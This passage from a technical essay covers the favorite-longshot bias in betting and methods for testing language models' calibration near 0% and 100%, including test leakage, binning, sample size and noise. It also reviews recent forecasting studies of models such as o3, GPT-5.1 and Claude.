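If only one explanation is allowed, these results favor a taste for risk, while the compound bets favor misperception. A model with both does better than a model with either alone. The results may conflict partly because the older method relies on simple formulas. Chiappori and colleagues found that, in the best-fitting model based on taste for risk, bettors are slightly cautious at odds of around 6/1 and like risk at shorter and longer odds, a pattern that the usual formulas rule out. Their own method assumes that everyone stakes the same amount and knows the true chances, so its probability curve measures how people weigh those chances and can't show whether they misjudge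 them.

### Errors that bettors may copy

All these models attribute the bias to the bettors themselves. But Green and colleagues found that at some of the 30 American tracks they studied, long shots returned about as much as favorites, while at others they returned far less. Taste for risk or misperception could explain this difference only if people in some towns liked risk or misjudged chances much more than people in others.

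Green and colleagues trace the difference to the *morning line*, a set of forecast odds that each track prints on its race cards. These odds have no effect on payouts, but on average they badly overstate the chances of longshots and understate those of favorites. A forecast of 30/1 implies a chance of about 3%, but only 83 of the 7,869 horses with that forecast (1.1%) won. Horses with an implied chance of 50% won 63% of the time. The tracks with the most misleading forecasts had the strongest favorite-longshot bias. During betting, the live odds stayed close to the forecasts until about 15 minutes before the race, when late money began to move toward the favorites. Race cards in Hong Kong, where Busche and Hall found no bias, print no morning line.

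The 2018 paper argues that tracks deceive bettors on purpose, because mispriced horses attract professional gamblers whose bets the tracks can tax. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the pattern, and a correlation across 30 tracks could have other causes. *Parallax and Tax* (2019), a later version of the paper, again finds that the accuracy of a track's forecasts predicts the size of its bias. If this explanation is right, many bettors have neither an unusual taste for risk nor a distorted sense of probability, and are acting on the track's distorted forecasts. A language model that learned its probabilities from betting prices would do something similar.

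### Biased prices from sound reasoning

In other theories, the bias arises even when every bettor reasons well and nobody loves risk. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, start from the fact that bettors in a pool can't revise their bets after seeing the final odds. Suppose two horses look evenly matched, and ten bettors each receive a private tip that is right 60% of the time. Each sensibly backs the horse their tip favors. If seven back A and three back B, A has 70% of the pool.

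Together, though, the tips favor A more strongly than its 70% price implies. Each tip for A multiplies A's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tip for B divides them by 1.5. The four extra tips for A therefore multiply its odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, so its chance of winning is 84%. The favorite is underpriced at 70% and the long shot is overpriced at 30%, although nobody made a mistake. The bettors would correct the prices if they could see the split and bet again, but by then betting has closed. The bias reverses when the tips are weak. If each tip is right only 52% of the time, the same split gives A a 58% chance, so 70% is too high.

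In Hyun Song Shin's theory from the early 1990s, bookmakers offer worse odds on long shots to protect themselves against customers with inside knowledge. Suppose that $98 of every $100 bet comes from ordinary bettors, who spread it according to the true chances, and $2 comes from insiders who know the winner. When a horse with an even chance wins, it has $51 on it instead of $50. When a horse with a 1% chance wins, it has about $3 on it instead of $1. Insiders therefore roughly triple what the bookmaker owes on the long shot but barely change what it owes on the favorite. The theory cannot explain the bias at American tracks, where the odds are calculated from the betting pool rather than set by a bookmaker. Shin's model also gives a method for removing the bias from bookmakers' odds.

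Karl Whelan disputes the theory even for bookmakers. *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2025) considers a market where ordinary bettors are right on average, and finds that a few insiders hardly change the odds on long shots relative to favorites. If insiders placed even a modest share of the bets, bookmakers would have to cut all their odds so far that ordinary customers would leave.

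Disagreement among traders can be enough to overprice long shots, as in Charles Manski's 2006 work on prediction markets. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. Each trader has $1 and spends it on whichever side looks cheap. The market balances at a price of 16.7 cents. At that price, the most optimistic sixth of traders buy six "yes" contracts each, while the other five-sixths buy 1.2 "no" contracts each at 83.3 cents, so the totals on each side are equal. The price is two-thirds too high even though the average belief is right. Optimists about a long shot have more influence on its price because their money buys more contracts. For an event with a 90% chance and beliefs spread between 80% and 100%, the price is too low, at 83.3 cents. Chiappori and colleagues describe a related model in which Gandhi and Serrano-Padial could explain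 the odds with about 70% of bettors holding correct beliefs and the rest holding noisier ones.

Snowberg and Wolfers argue that compound bets are also evidence against Shin's and Manski's theories, if bettors judge each compound bet as a single event. They group Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory with misperception because, in that theory, bettors face prices that differ from the true chances for informational reasons.

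### Weighting as a response to noise

Prelec's formula describes how people weigh probabilities but doesn't explain why. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain stores a probability as a noisy signal and then estimates the original. It combines the signal with a *prior*, an expectation about which probabilities are common. Its estimate is the average of all the probabilities that could have produced the signal, each weighted by how plausible it is.

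Three forces then distort the estimate. Because a probability can't be below 0% or above 100%, noise near either end pushes estimates inward. The prior pulls estimates toward the values the person expects. The third force, which Tong and colleagues consider the main source of the usual curve, comes from differences in precision along the scale. Suppose the brain stores log odds with the same amount of noise everywhere. A signal of 5% then fits true values of 1.9% and 12.5% equally well, since both are one unit away in log odds. Their midpoint is about 7%, so the best guess is above 5%. The same effect lowers guesses near 100%.

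This explanation works only if people are more sensitive to differences near 0% and 100% than to differences in the middle. Tong and colleagues tested it on data from 86 people who judged what percentage of the dots in a picture were a certain color. They estimated from the data how precise people were at each point on the scale, and found the highest precision at the two ends. Their model fitted better than both a model with equal precision everywhere and the leading log-odds model. The same pattern appeared when people priced lotteries and chose between gambles. In a new experiment, the percentages of dots clustered around two values, and people's priors shifted to match while their pattern of precision stayed the same.

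In the noise account, the distortion arises in perception, but a person whose prior is right is still perfectly calibrated. Such a person may say 7% on average when the true chance is 5%, but the events they put at 7% also include some with a true chance of 12% that seemed less likely, and 7% of all the events they put at 7% happen. Averaging many people's estimates removes the noise but leaves the pull toward the middle, so a crowd would put nearly every 5% event at about 7%. A language model that learned the crowd's average would then give estimates too close to the middle, even if each person it learned from was well calibrated.

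## Measuring calibration at the ends of the scale

A calibration test compares a model's stated probabilities with what happened. Near 0% and 100%, the test needs many questions, and small faults in the questions or the records can look like distortions in the model's probabilities.

### Choosing the questions

The cleanest test is to ask a model about future events and wait for the outcomes. That can take months, so researchers usually *backtest* the model on questions that have already resolved, choosing ones that resolved after its training data ends so that the answers shouldn't be in that data.

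The end dates that developers publish are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that its data ran to November 2023, a month past the official date. GPT-4o then gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in the middle of that month. The model may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October, but leaving a gap of a few months after the official date is a sensible precaution.

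When a study compares several models, the gap between training data and test questions has to start after the latest training cutoff among them. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions and left a gap by excluding those that resolved in the first half of 2025. But one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had training data that ran to January 2026. Of the 1,152 questions they counted as new to it, 488 had resolved before that month.

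The choice of questions can also give answers away. One set contained the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If a question like that has already resolved by 2024, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the date of the test. Questions written from old news reports have a related problem. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would put that near 0%, but question writers tend to take such details from reports of things that happened. In a set full of such questions, a sound forecast of 1% would look much too low.

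Web search brings in more leaks. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that date filters let later material through, and that telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't reliably work. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed something about the future. If leaks were independent, a forecast using 20 results would have a 28% chance of including at least one leak.

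A partial leak makes a model look too moderate, which matters here because the favorite-longshot bias looks the same. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leak as a pull toward the outcome:

stated probability = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a model's forecast is a weighted average of its honest forecast and the outcome, with weight w on the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. If the honest forecast is 5% and w is 0.3, the model gives 3.5% to events that don't happen and 33.5% to events that do. Both numbers are too close to the middle, because none of the events at 3.5% happen and all of the events at 33.5% do. A little exposure to outcomes is enough to cause this. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, and removed the outcomes from one copy's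 documents. They estimated w at 0.24 for questions with a single document that stated the outcome, and at 0.42 for questions with 64 documents.

The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of it on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after their data ended, and four of the five still appeared to have leaks. But training data is more informative about the period just after it ends than about later months, so a model's scores fall with time even if nothing has leaked.

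### Asking, binning and fitting

Alur and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same question vary from run to run, because one run may miss a key fact or start from the wrong base rate. Researchers should therefore ask each question several times, in more than one wording, and keep every answer.

The next step is to sort the answers into bins and count how many events in each bin happened. Ten equal bins, the common choice, are too coarse because everything from 0% to 10% goes into one. Suppose half the answers in that bin are 4%, for events that happen 1% of the time, and half are 6%, for events that happen 9% of the time. The average answer is 5% and 5% of the events happen, so the bin shows no error. Bins with edges at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and at the same distances from 100%, would separate the two groups and show the error in each. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% need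 their own count because their log odds are infinite.

The recalibration slope needs to be fitted separately at each end of the scale. Suppose the events a model puts at 2% happen 4% of the time, those at 50% happen half the time, and those at 98% happen 99% of the time. The model is too extreme at the low end and too moderate at the high end, but a single line fitted to equal numbers of events from the three groups has a slope of 0.94, which looks nearly perfect. In a fit to the low end alone, the intercept *a* describes events at 50%, where there are no data, so it is more useful to report the frequency the line predicts for events the model puts at 2%.

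### How many questions it takes

Suppose a model says 3% and the true chance is 2%. The number of independent questions needed to detect the difference is roughly

n = [ 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)) + 0.84 × √(t(1 − t)) ]² / (s − t)²

where s is the stated probability and t the true one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With s at 3% and t at 2%, n is about 2,000. If 3% were right, about 61 events would happen in 2,045 questions. If 2% were right, about 41 would, and the test would reject 3% at 46 or fewer.

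| Stated | True | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 150 |
| 5% | 2% | 330 |
| 3% | 2% | 2,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.2% | 21,000 |

These numbers are for a single stated probability. If a tenth of a model's answers were 3%, the whole test would need about 20,000 questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, with between one and four on some subjects. Fitting a slope takes fewer questions than testing each stated probability separately, because it pools all the answers at one end of the scale, but it assumes that the errors there follow a line.

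Related questions provide less evidence about calibration than the same number of independent questions. Alur and colleagues built a test of 1,610 questions by asking about each of 322 markets on five dates. If a model gives a market a 3% chance on all five dates, the five answers provide only as much evidence as one, because they share the same outcome. For groups of m questions whose outcomes have correlation r, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent questions by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose 2,000 questions come in groups of ten, and each event has a 2% chance, which rises to about 12% if another event in its group happens. The correlation is then about 0.1, and the 2,000 questions provide as much evidence as about 1,050 independent ones.

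Related questions can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking of each of 100 cardinals whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who says 1% every time is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them must win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to the rest. One of the five 10% forecasts comes true, a rate of 20%, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated. Paleka and colleagues treat the example as a weakness of calibration as a measure, but it covers only one conclave, and the second forecaster could be perfectly calibrated over many.

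To compute an interval, the researcher should therefore draw whole groups of related questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many groups as in the original data, then refit the slope. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes form the interval. Zhang and Stadie group questions by source and month. Li and colleagues drew single markets, so their intervals are probably too narrow wherever several markets depended on the same event. Grouping can change the estimate as well as its interval, as it did for Polymarket's long shots. No grouping fully handles an event like a presidential election, which affects hundreds of questions at once, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

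### Overall scores that miss the tails

Many studies report an *average calibration error*. They group a model's answers into bins by stated probability, measure the gap between stated probability and actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives a probability of 3% in a tenth of its answers, for events that happen 1% of the time, and its other answers are perfectly calibrated. Its average error is only 0.2 percentage points, even though it overstates one group of risks threefold.

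The Brier score has a similar weakness when a test mixes rare events with events that are as likely as not. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. The first forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% questions, and scores 0.125. The second knows nothing about the 5% questions but has some skill on the 50% questions, and gets a better score of about 0.10.

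The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had language models forecast quantities in simulated strategy games, such as the size of a treasury, so that no outcome could have leaked to the models. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions scored by the Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.45. When the models instead gave a range of possible values, more capable models did worse at the longest horizon, with a correlation of −0.42. They had followed a growth trend too far and set the top of the range too high. A question about one ordinary threshold, such as whether the treasury will exceed its earlier level, barely penalizes this error. Questions about several thresholds, including extreme ones, would detect more of it.

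A simpler measure for the tails divides the number of events that happened by the number expected, which is the sum of the stated probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses this ratio because weather forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still wrong about extremes. For 2,000 answers of 3%, the expected number is 60, so if 40 events happen, the ratio is 0.67.

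### The noise trap

Random mistakes can make the same model look too extreme or too moderate, depending on how the researcher reads the data. Suppose half the questions have a true chance of 1% and half have a true chance of 10%. The model gives one of these two numbers each time, but a fifth of the time it picks the wrong one. Out of 1,000 questions, this is what to expect:

| | True chance 1% | True chance 10% | Events that happen | Share that happen |
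|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model says 1% | 400 questions | 100 questions | 4 + 10 = 14 | 2.8% |
| Model says 10% | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1 + 40 = 41 | 8.2% |

When events are grouped by the model's answer (the rows), those it puts at 1% happen 2.8% of the time, and those it puts at 10% happen 8.2% of the time. The model looks too extreme, with a recalibration slope of 0.47. Grouping the same answers by the true chance of each event (the columns) makes the model look too moderate, because its average answer is 2.8% when the true chance is 1% and 8.2% when the true chance is 10%. The model actually has no tendency to exaggerate or hedge.

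Psychologists who compared people's answers with known probabilities had generally found the answers too cautious, while those who grouped events by the answers had found people overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalyzed three studies and found both results in each set of data. It then showed that true judgments plus random error could produce this pattern. That does not prove that all overconfidence is noise, and a critique in the same journal, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), took up the question.

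The trap could partly explain why studies of people conflict. The study of causes of death compared estimates with true frequencies and found the estimates too moderate. The study of national security officials grouped claims by stated confidence and found that confidence too extreme. Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) argue more broadly that contradictory findings about rare events can come from two separate sources of error.

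Nobody knows the true chance of a real event, so researchers who test a model against outcomes can only group events by the model's answer and check how often the events in each group happened. Noise in the answers lowers the slope of observed frequency against the model's answer. A slope below 1 may therefore come from noise alone, but a slope above 1 means that the answers are compressed toward the middle of the scale by more than enough to offset the noise.

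Averaging repeated answers helps to separate noise from consistent mistakes. Zhang and Stadie show that the effect of random variation between wordings shrinks in proportion to the number of answers averaged. A researcher can fit the slope to single answers, then to averages of two, five and ten. If the slope rises from 0.8 to about 1, noise was at least part of the problem. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes consistently, and it can also raise the slope for reasons other than reduced noise.

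### The averaging trap

Averaged forecasts tend to be too moderate even when each forecaster is sound. Baron and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.

The first reason is that an answer near 0% or 100% has less room to miss on one side than on the other. Suppose an event has a 2% chance, and three answers are equally spaced in log odds: 0.45%, 2% and 8.4%. The high answer is 6.4 points too high, but the low one can't be more than 2 points too low, so the average is 3.6%. The median is still 2%, and so is the result of averaging the log odds and converting back to a percentage. Consistent with this, Alur and colleagues report that in a forecasting survey, the public's median answer to each question had a better Brier score than the mean (0.145 compared with 0.159), although this could also be because the median gives less influence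 to careless answers.

The second reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Two forecasters each hold a separate piece of evidence that divides the odds by five, so each correctly estimates 2.2%. Together, the two pieces of evidence divide the odds by 25, which gives a chance of 0.4%. The mean, the median and the average log odds of the two forecasts all give 2.2%, so all three are too moderate.

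Baron and colleagues point out that the median can therefore help tell the two reasons apart. If the mean is too moderate and the median isn't, the first reason is probably enough to explain it. For a language model answering from memory, the second reason should matter little, because every run has the same training. It matters more when each run does its own web search, or when the average covers different models. However, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that the best way to combine forecasts sometimes pulls the average toward the middle, so not every average needs correcting toward the ends of the scale.

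A slope of 1.2 for the average of ten answers is thus weak evidence that the model itself is too moderate. The test should report slopes for single answers and for their median and mean.

### Faults in the answer key and the wording

Some studies save time by comparing a model's answers with market prices instead of outcomes, but prices can be wrong too. Le estimates that a Kalshi price of 75 cents corresponds to a chance of about 89% in politics and 69% in weather. A model that correctly gave a political event an 89% chance would look 14 points too confident next to that price. Treating the price as the true chance also means reading down the columns of the noise table, so the model's random mistakes look like caution. A model that can search the web may also find the price and copy it, so Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets from their searches.

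Recorded outcomes can be wrong too. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when software looks up how questions resolved. If 2% of the records are wrong, events with a true chance of 1% appear to happen about 3% of the time, because almost all the errors for these events turn a "no" into a "yes". A perfectly calibrated model then looks far too extreme. The same errors hardly matter near the middle of the scale. Researchers should therefore check by hand every event that was given a probability below 5% but recorded as happening, and every event that was given a probability above 95% but recorded as not happening.

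Rounded answers make it harder to measure a model's calibration near 0% and 100%. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% turns 3% into 5%, which is too moderate, and 2% into 0%, which is too extreme. A model that never goes below 1% overstates a 0.1% chance at least tenfold. The human forecasts used for comparison are often rounded too. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites research showing that typical forecasters favor multiples of 10%, while the best ones use single percentage points. To get finer answers, researchers can ask the model for a decimal place or for a chance of "1 in" some number, and they should report how many answers are still round.

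Finally, most questions are worded so that "yes" is the less likely answer. In Le's data, 38% of Kalshi's markets resolved "yes", and only 24% of its weather markets did. A test built from such questions has too few likely events to measure compression well. Asking each question both ways adds likely events, though both versions depend on the same event, so the pair still counts as one question. It also reveals any lean toward "yes". If a model gives 4% to "Will the bill pass?" and 98% to "Will the bill fail to pass?", the total is 102%, which is a slight lean toward "yes".

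### Checklist

1. Use questions that resolved at least a few months after the latest training date of any model in the test, and that could have resolved either way by then.
2. Ask each question several times and both ways round, and keep every answer.
3. Score against outcomes, not prices, and check the surprising outcomes by hand.
4. Use narrow bins below 10% and above 90%, with exact 0% and 100% answers counted separately.
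5. Fit *a* and *b* at each end, for single answers, medians and means.
6. Compute intervals by resampling groups of related events.
7. Report the number of independent groups at each end, and don't read a small sample's failure to find an error as proof of calibration.

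## What the forecasts of current models show

Tests of current models have had conflicting results on whether their probabilities are too close to 50% or too extreme. One forecasting system scored better when its builders pushed its probabilities toward 0% and 100%, but a newer model scored worse after the same adjustment. Most of these tests were much better at measuring accuracy for mid-range probabilities than for those near 0% or 100%.

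### A system that improved when its forecasts became bolder

The main evidence for compression comes from the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs OpenAI's o3 language model ten times on each question, and each run searches the news and produces a probability. Another agent looks into disagreements between the runs, and a formula then moves the combined forecast away from 50%.

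The formula multiplies log odds by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 30% into 19% and 70% into 81%. Alur and colleagues tested it on 498 questions from ForecastBench, which draws on prediction markets and public data such as share prices. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182. Averaging ten runs lowered the score to 0.1140, and applying the formula to that average lowered it to 0.1076, a bigger gain than averaging gave.

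Alur and colleagues conclude that language models hedge toward 50%. They give the example of a model that forecasts 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%, but this exaggerates the hedging they found. Correcting 60% to 85% would require multiplying the log-odds by 4.3, and the multiplier that worked best for their system was 2.27.

They also give two examples from o3's written reasoning. One question asked whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-meter freestyle a month later, which he did. The record had stood for 14 years, and o3 put the chance of Cielo losing it in any given week at about 0.13%. After allowing for other risks, o3 estimated a 98% chance that he would keep the record, then cut that to 97% to "hedge" against unknowns.

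So o3 wrote a more cautious number than the 98% it had just reached. But the 98% was a written number too, and researchers need probes to get closer to the internal estimate. It's less clear that 97% was too low. The month included the Paris Olympics, when swimmers are more likely than usual to break records, and one outcome can't show whether 97% or 98% was better. The formula also raises the forecast by far more than o3 lowered it. A multiplier of 1.12 would turn 97% back into 98%, while √3 turns it into 99.8%.

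The other example is weaker. The question was whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, as it had about 61% of the time in the past. o3 lowered its forecast from 62% to 60%, and the index rose. A forecaster with no special knowledge should have said about 61%, so 60% is little evidence of excessive caution.

### Why the gain says little about 3% or 97%

The biggest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The arithmetic of the adjustment partly explains this pattern. The table shows how the √3 adjustment changes a forecast, and how much the expected Brier score would fall if the adjusted forecast were the true probability.

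| Forecast | After multiplying log odds by √3 | Fall in Brier score if the new number is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 0.0047 |
| 30% | 19% | 0.0127 |
| 20% | 8.3% | 0.0137 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.0061 |
| 3% | 0.24% | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001 |

If the original forecast was right, the score rises by the same amount. Suppose that events o3 puts at 3% happen 3% of the time. The formula would then divide a correct probability by twelve, but the Brier score for those events would rise by only 0.0008. Gains on forecasts in the middle of the range could easily hide that. The log score would worsen by 0.048, about sixty times as much. Alur and colleagues don't compare stated and actual frequencies near 0% and 100%, so their result doesn't show whether the formula helps or harms there.

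Even in the middle of the scale, the gain may have little to do with o3. The formula adjusted averages of ten runs, and averages tend to be too moderate even when each forecast is sound. ForecastBench also has forecasts from *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Alur and colleagues took the median forecast of about eight superforecasters on each question and found that the best multiplier for those medians was 1.72, almost exactly the √3 used for the system.

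The system's own best multiplier, 2.27, was higher, so o3 may hedge more than the superforecasters did. But raising the multiplier from 1.73 to 2.27 improved the system's score only modestly. The questions also date from July 2024, and those about share prices depended on the same market movements, so a multiplier fitted to them may not suit another period.

Alur and colleagues write that the hedging is "likely" a result of training on human ratings. This is a conjecture, since they didn't compare o3 with a version that lacked this training. The superforecasters' 1.72 suggests that the training isn't the full explanation, because the superforecasters hedged without it.

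### The same formula on a newer model

A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried √3 on forecasts by GPT-5.1, and the Brier score got worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| ForecastBench questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
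| Forecasts that the formula changed | Averages of ten runs | Single runs |
| Market prices | Apparently shown for the 76 market questions | Market websites blocked |
| Brier score before and after | 0.1140 → 0.1076 | 0.1517 → 0.1542 |

The third row is probably the most important. An appendix to the later paper describes the formula's inputs as averages, but 0.1517 is the score of a single run, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417.

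Single runs of GPT-5.1 were also noisy. Averaging several runs lowers the Brier score by the average squared distance between the runs and their mean. For GPT-5.1 the score fell by about 0.0100, so a typical run was about 10 percentage points from the mean. For o3 it fell by 0.0042, which corresponds to about 6.5 points.

Noise can make the formula harmful for single runs but helpful for their average. Suppose an event has a one-in-three chance, and a model puts it at 10% in half its runs and 70% in the other half. The average is 40%, and the formula with √3 changes it to 33%, almost exactly the true chance. The same formula changes the single-run forecasts to 2% and 81%, both further from the truth.

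GPT-5.1's answers to opposite questions suggest the same thing. Yuan and colleagues asked for the chance that each event would happen and, separately, the chance that it would not. In single runs, the two numbers typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. Using √3 made the mismatch worse. Averaging ten runs cut it from 22 points to about 11, but should have cut it to about 7 if the mismatch were entirely random. Some of the mismatch therefore persists from run to run, perhaps because the model leans toward "yes" or toward "no". The paper reports squared errors, which don't show the direction of any such lean.

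Alternatively, GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3, or the 2026 questions may have suited extreme forecasts less. The prompt is unlikely to be the cause. It warned GPT-5.1 that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have made the model more cautious and the formula more useful. Applying √3 to GPT-5.1's ten-run averages would help distinguish between these explanations.

The result also doesn't show that GPT-5.1's forecasts were too extreme. A multiplier of 1.1 might have improved them even though 1.73 was too large. The increase of 0.0025 is small, and Yuan and colleagues tested whether their method beat the formula, not whether the formula was worse than leaving the forecasts unchanged. Neither their paper nor the earlier one gives separate results for forecasts near 0% and 100%.

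### Models that could see market prices

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of live questions from the Kalshi exchange. The test covered 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news sources and the current Kalshi prices. The average calibration error was 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5 and 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 6.9 for the prices themselves. These two models did more than copy the prices, but the test can't show how well calibrated they would be without seeing the prices.

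o3 had the lowest calibration error of all. Yang and colleagues write that it was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. That isn't necessarily good calibration. If almost none of o3's low-probability events happened, its forecasts were well calibrated only if most of them were close to 0%. If most were near 5%, they were too high. A bin that runs from 0% to 10% doesn't separate the two cases.

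Many of the low forecasts were also easy. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no contracts, an average of 53 per event, and in an event such as a championship only one contract can resolve "yes".

Yang and colleagues also conclude that models are more cautious than markets. They compared forecasts with market prices on a sample of 100 events, using only contracts that resolved "yes". Most models gave these contracts lower probabilities than the market did. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, rarely came close to 100% even when the market was nearly certain. Forecasts from GPT-5 and Grok 4 were closer to the market prices.

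Looking only at contracts that resolved "yes" makes a forecaster with less information than the market seem too cautious, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of a group of events happen. The market prices each event at 90% or 10%, and a model with less information gives each one 70% or 30%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so events the model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Among the events that happen, the market's average price is 82% and the model's average forecast is 58%, so the model seems too cautious by 24 percentage points.

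### Models that forecast from memory

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* reaches the opposite conclusion, that models are far too confident. It used a test called KalshiBench to evaluate five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The models had no news articles to read. They answered each question "yes" or "no", then gave the chance of "yes" as a number from 0 to 100.

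GPT-5.2's average calibration error of 39.5 points, which the paper takes as evidence that longer reasoning harms calibration, mostly reflects a misunderstanding about the question. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, and only one of its 300 numbers was below 50. If the numbers were probabilities of "yes", it would have given at least 230 events a probability of 50% or more while predicting that they wouldn't happen. It had evidently rated its confidence in its own answers, so "no" followed by 95 meant a 5% chance of "yes", but the calibration error treats it as a 95% chance.

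Three other models seem to have made the same mistake some of the time:

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Wrong answers when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 27.7% |

The confusion doesn't affect the last column. There, both a 5 and a 95 count as 95% confidence, and the model's "yes" or "no" is scored as right or wrong. A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time at that level, and all five were wrong more often than that.

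Claude Opus 4.5's numbers mostly agree with its answers, so one can read them as probabilities. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%, with an average of 5.4%, and seven of them (19.4%) happened. It gave 20 events a probability above 90%, with an average of 94.6%, and 14 of them (70%) happened. A line through those two points has a recalibration slope of about 0.4, which means the forecasts were much too extreme. If the questions were independent, then at each end a calibrated model would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of getting this many surprises.

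This is the most direct measurement in any of these studies of how a recent model forecasts very likely and very unlikely events, and it uses 56 forecasts. Part of the error may be random, since each forecast was a single answer and noise lowers the slope. Claude also lacked about six months of news, because its training data ended in April 2025 and the questions resolved about six months later. It should have given fewer extreme probabilities for that reason, so its confidence was still a mistake. But the mistake might be smaller when the model can search the news, as o3 and GPT-5.1 could in the ForecastBench tests.

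### Forecasts of fast-growing quantities

In the strategy games that Merrill and colleagues used, more capable models set the top of their ranges too high. The researchers asked 29 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, for percentiles. A model's 90th percentile, for example, is the value that it gives the outcome a 90% chance of staying below.

They scored each percentile with the *pinball loss*. For a 90th percentile of q and an outcome of y, the loss is

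0.9 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.1 × (q − y) if y is below it.

If an epidemic ends with 200 cases a day, a forecast with a 90th percentile of 1,000 has a loss of 80, and a forecast with a 90th percentile of 10,000 has a loss of 980. For short-range forecasts in the games, more capable models had much better 90th percentiles, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between capability and accuracy. At the longest range the correlation was −0.57, so more capable models tended to be less accurate. The correlation for the 10th percentile did not change in this way.

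To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed them, and showed the models only the growth phase. More capable models made worse forecasts (correlation −0.62). When growth before the fall was linear, more capable models made better forecasts (correlation 0.61). The problem therefore occurs only when growth accelerates and then reverses.

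The pattern also appeared in real data, including 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962. The researchers didn't select seasons for their severity, so the result doesn't depend on choosing well-known extreme events. The pattern did not appear for influenza, which grew less explosively.

Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. When the researchers told them that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a particular country, the more capable models became the better forecasters. A similar hint made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation. It still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

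A 90th percentile that is too high implies too large a probability on a yes-or-no question about extreme growth. A model might give a 10% chance that cases will pass 10,000 when the true chance is 2%. This resembles bettors' overestimation of long shots, but here the cause is relying too heavily on a trend. Someone who saw only the 10% could mistake it for caution or for a habit copied from betting markets.

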